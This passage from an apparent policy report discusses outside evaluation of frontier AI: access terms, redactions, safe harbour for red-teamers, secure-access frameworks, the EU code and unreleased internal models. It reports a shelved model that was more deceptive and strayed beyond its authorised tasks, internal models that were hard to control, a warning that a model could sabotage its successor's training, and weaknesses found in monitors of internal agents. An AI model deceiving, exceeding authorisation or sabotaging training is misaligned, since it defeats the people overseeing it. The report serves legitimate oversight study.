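| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | No redactions |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Any information not already public | Most of the key evidence redacted |
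| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Complaint about narrowed access |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), began under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from it, but redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment, whose terms look more generous. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had read only one document, while the November team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Companies are therefore likely to ask for more cuts as they give evaluators deeper access, which makes the right to describe those cuts more important. OpenAI's 2019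 contract with its GPT-2 partners allowed it to refuse publication only on safety grounds. Protecting trade secrets is a broader reason and harder for outsiders to check.

### Protecting researchers without a contract

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company. They can examine publicly available hosted models, but a company's terms of use may forbid requests that reveal faults. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that researchers avoid useful work for fear of losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies to promise legal protection, meaning no lawsuits against people who test a model in good faith and report faults responsibly, and technical protection, meaning no account suspensions for that testing. An independent body, such as a university, would help decide who qualifies for the technical protection.

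*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by proposing a standard form for reporting faults, company programmes that accept reports about all kinds of harm, and a shared system for passing reports on. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and at present a researcher might have to find the right contact at every company.

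These protections would burden developers little, since researchers would be using products already on sale and would learn no trade secrets. The difficulty is telling a researcher from an attacker posing as one. A university or another independent body could check identities and research plans, much as the companies already do for security workers. Companies cannot protect researchers from criminal law, so testing for AI CSAM would still need permission from the state. A safe harbour also does not give researchers access to a model that the company keeps private.

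### Secure access and the EU code

RUSI brought together evaluators, developers and security specialists to work out how companies could safely give outsiders access to restricted models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends. It matches these risks with six kinds of access, which range from sending requests to using the developer's computers, so that a company can choose precautions for the access it is giving. For instance, a tester who only sends requests does not need the same controls as one who works with training data.

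The approach should make it harder for companies to refuse all access by citing general security concerns. It also gives evaluators duties of their own, which recent events support. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys and used up a substantial amount of its credit with AI companies. In May, other attackers probed its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works with several developers would be an attractive target because a thief could learn about all of them at once.

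Google supported the RUSI project and staff from leading developers took part, so the framework reflects what companies might accept. It covers closed models, but not open ones or access for government regulators. Some precautions affect the evaluators' independence. If an employee watches evaluators throughout their work, the evaluators will find it harder to take secrets away, but other employees may be less willing to speak to them honestly.

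The EU has come closer to requiring outside access. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, several times as long as evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 had. After releasing a model, companies that sign must also let outside evaluators use the version with the fewest safeguards and read its reasoning.

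The code does not define "appropriate" precisely. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to their three levels. On that reading, a company would have to offer at least level 1, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code allows other interpretations. Their levels do not cover publication, the main subject of the autumn's disputes.

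### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also decide not to release a model at all. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

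The decision suggests that internal tests can stop a commercial launch, which sceptics of voluntary safety rules might have doubted. It also left outsiders unable to examine the model's faults. Researchers could have learned from the failed model, for example by checking whether their own methods would have caught the same problems.

GPT-6.1 Astra may not be an exception. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training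 new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents the misuse that earlier releases made possible. Criminals cannot ask it to write malware, and nobody can download it unless someone steals the weights. But employees still use it for work, often with access to the company's code and computers. The break-in at Hugging Face involved unreleased models, so a model can harm people outside the company even if they cannot use it. Apollo Research also warns that a model might sabotage the training of its successor, which the company could later release to the public.

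Anthropic accepts part of this argument. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Public scrutiny largely ends when a company keeps a model to itself. Researchers cannot try to break its safeguards or repeat the developer's tests, and users cannot report strange behaviour. The company can still publish a system card, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but readers have to take the results on trust. Outsiders can still check some of what an unreleased model produces. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Other mathematicians can check that proof without using the model, but they cannot check in the same way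 whether the model is safe for Anthropic's staff to use.

Reviews tied to a release date do not help much here either. The American government's voluntary review and most tests by outside evaluators take place in the lead-up to a release, so they may never begin if a company never plans to release a model. An alternative is to examine companies at regular intervals, including whatever models their staff are using at the time.

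Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report points out. METR staff also spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and later took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses.

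These are the faults that matter most when a company keeps a model for internal use, because its own monitoring is then the main protection against the model. Outsiders had to work within the companies to find them, and both companies could have refused to let them in. When METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators' expertise matters as well as their access. She also wanted tests that others could repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For an internal model, the company would have to let in a second evaluator to run the same tests and publish its own conclusions.
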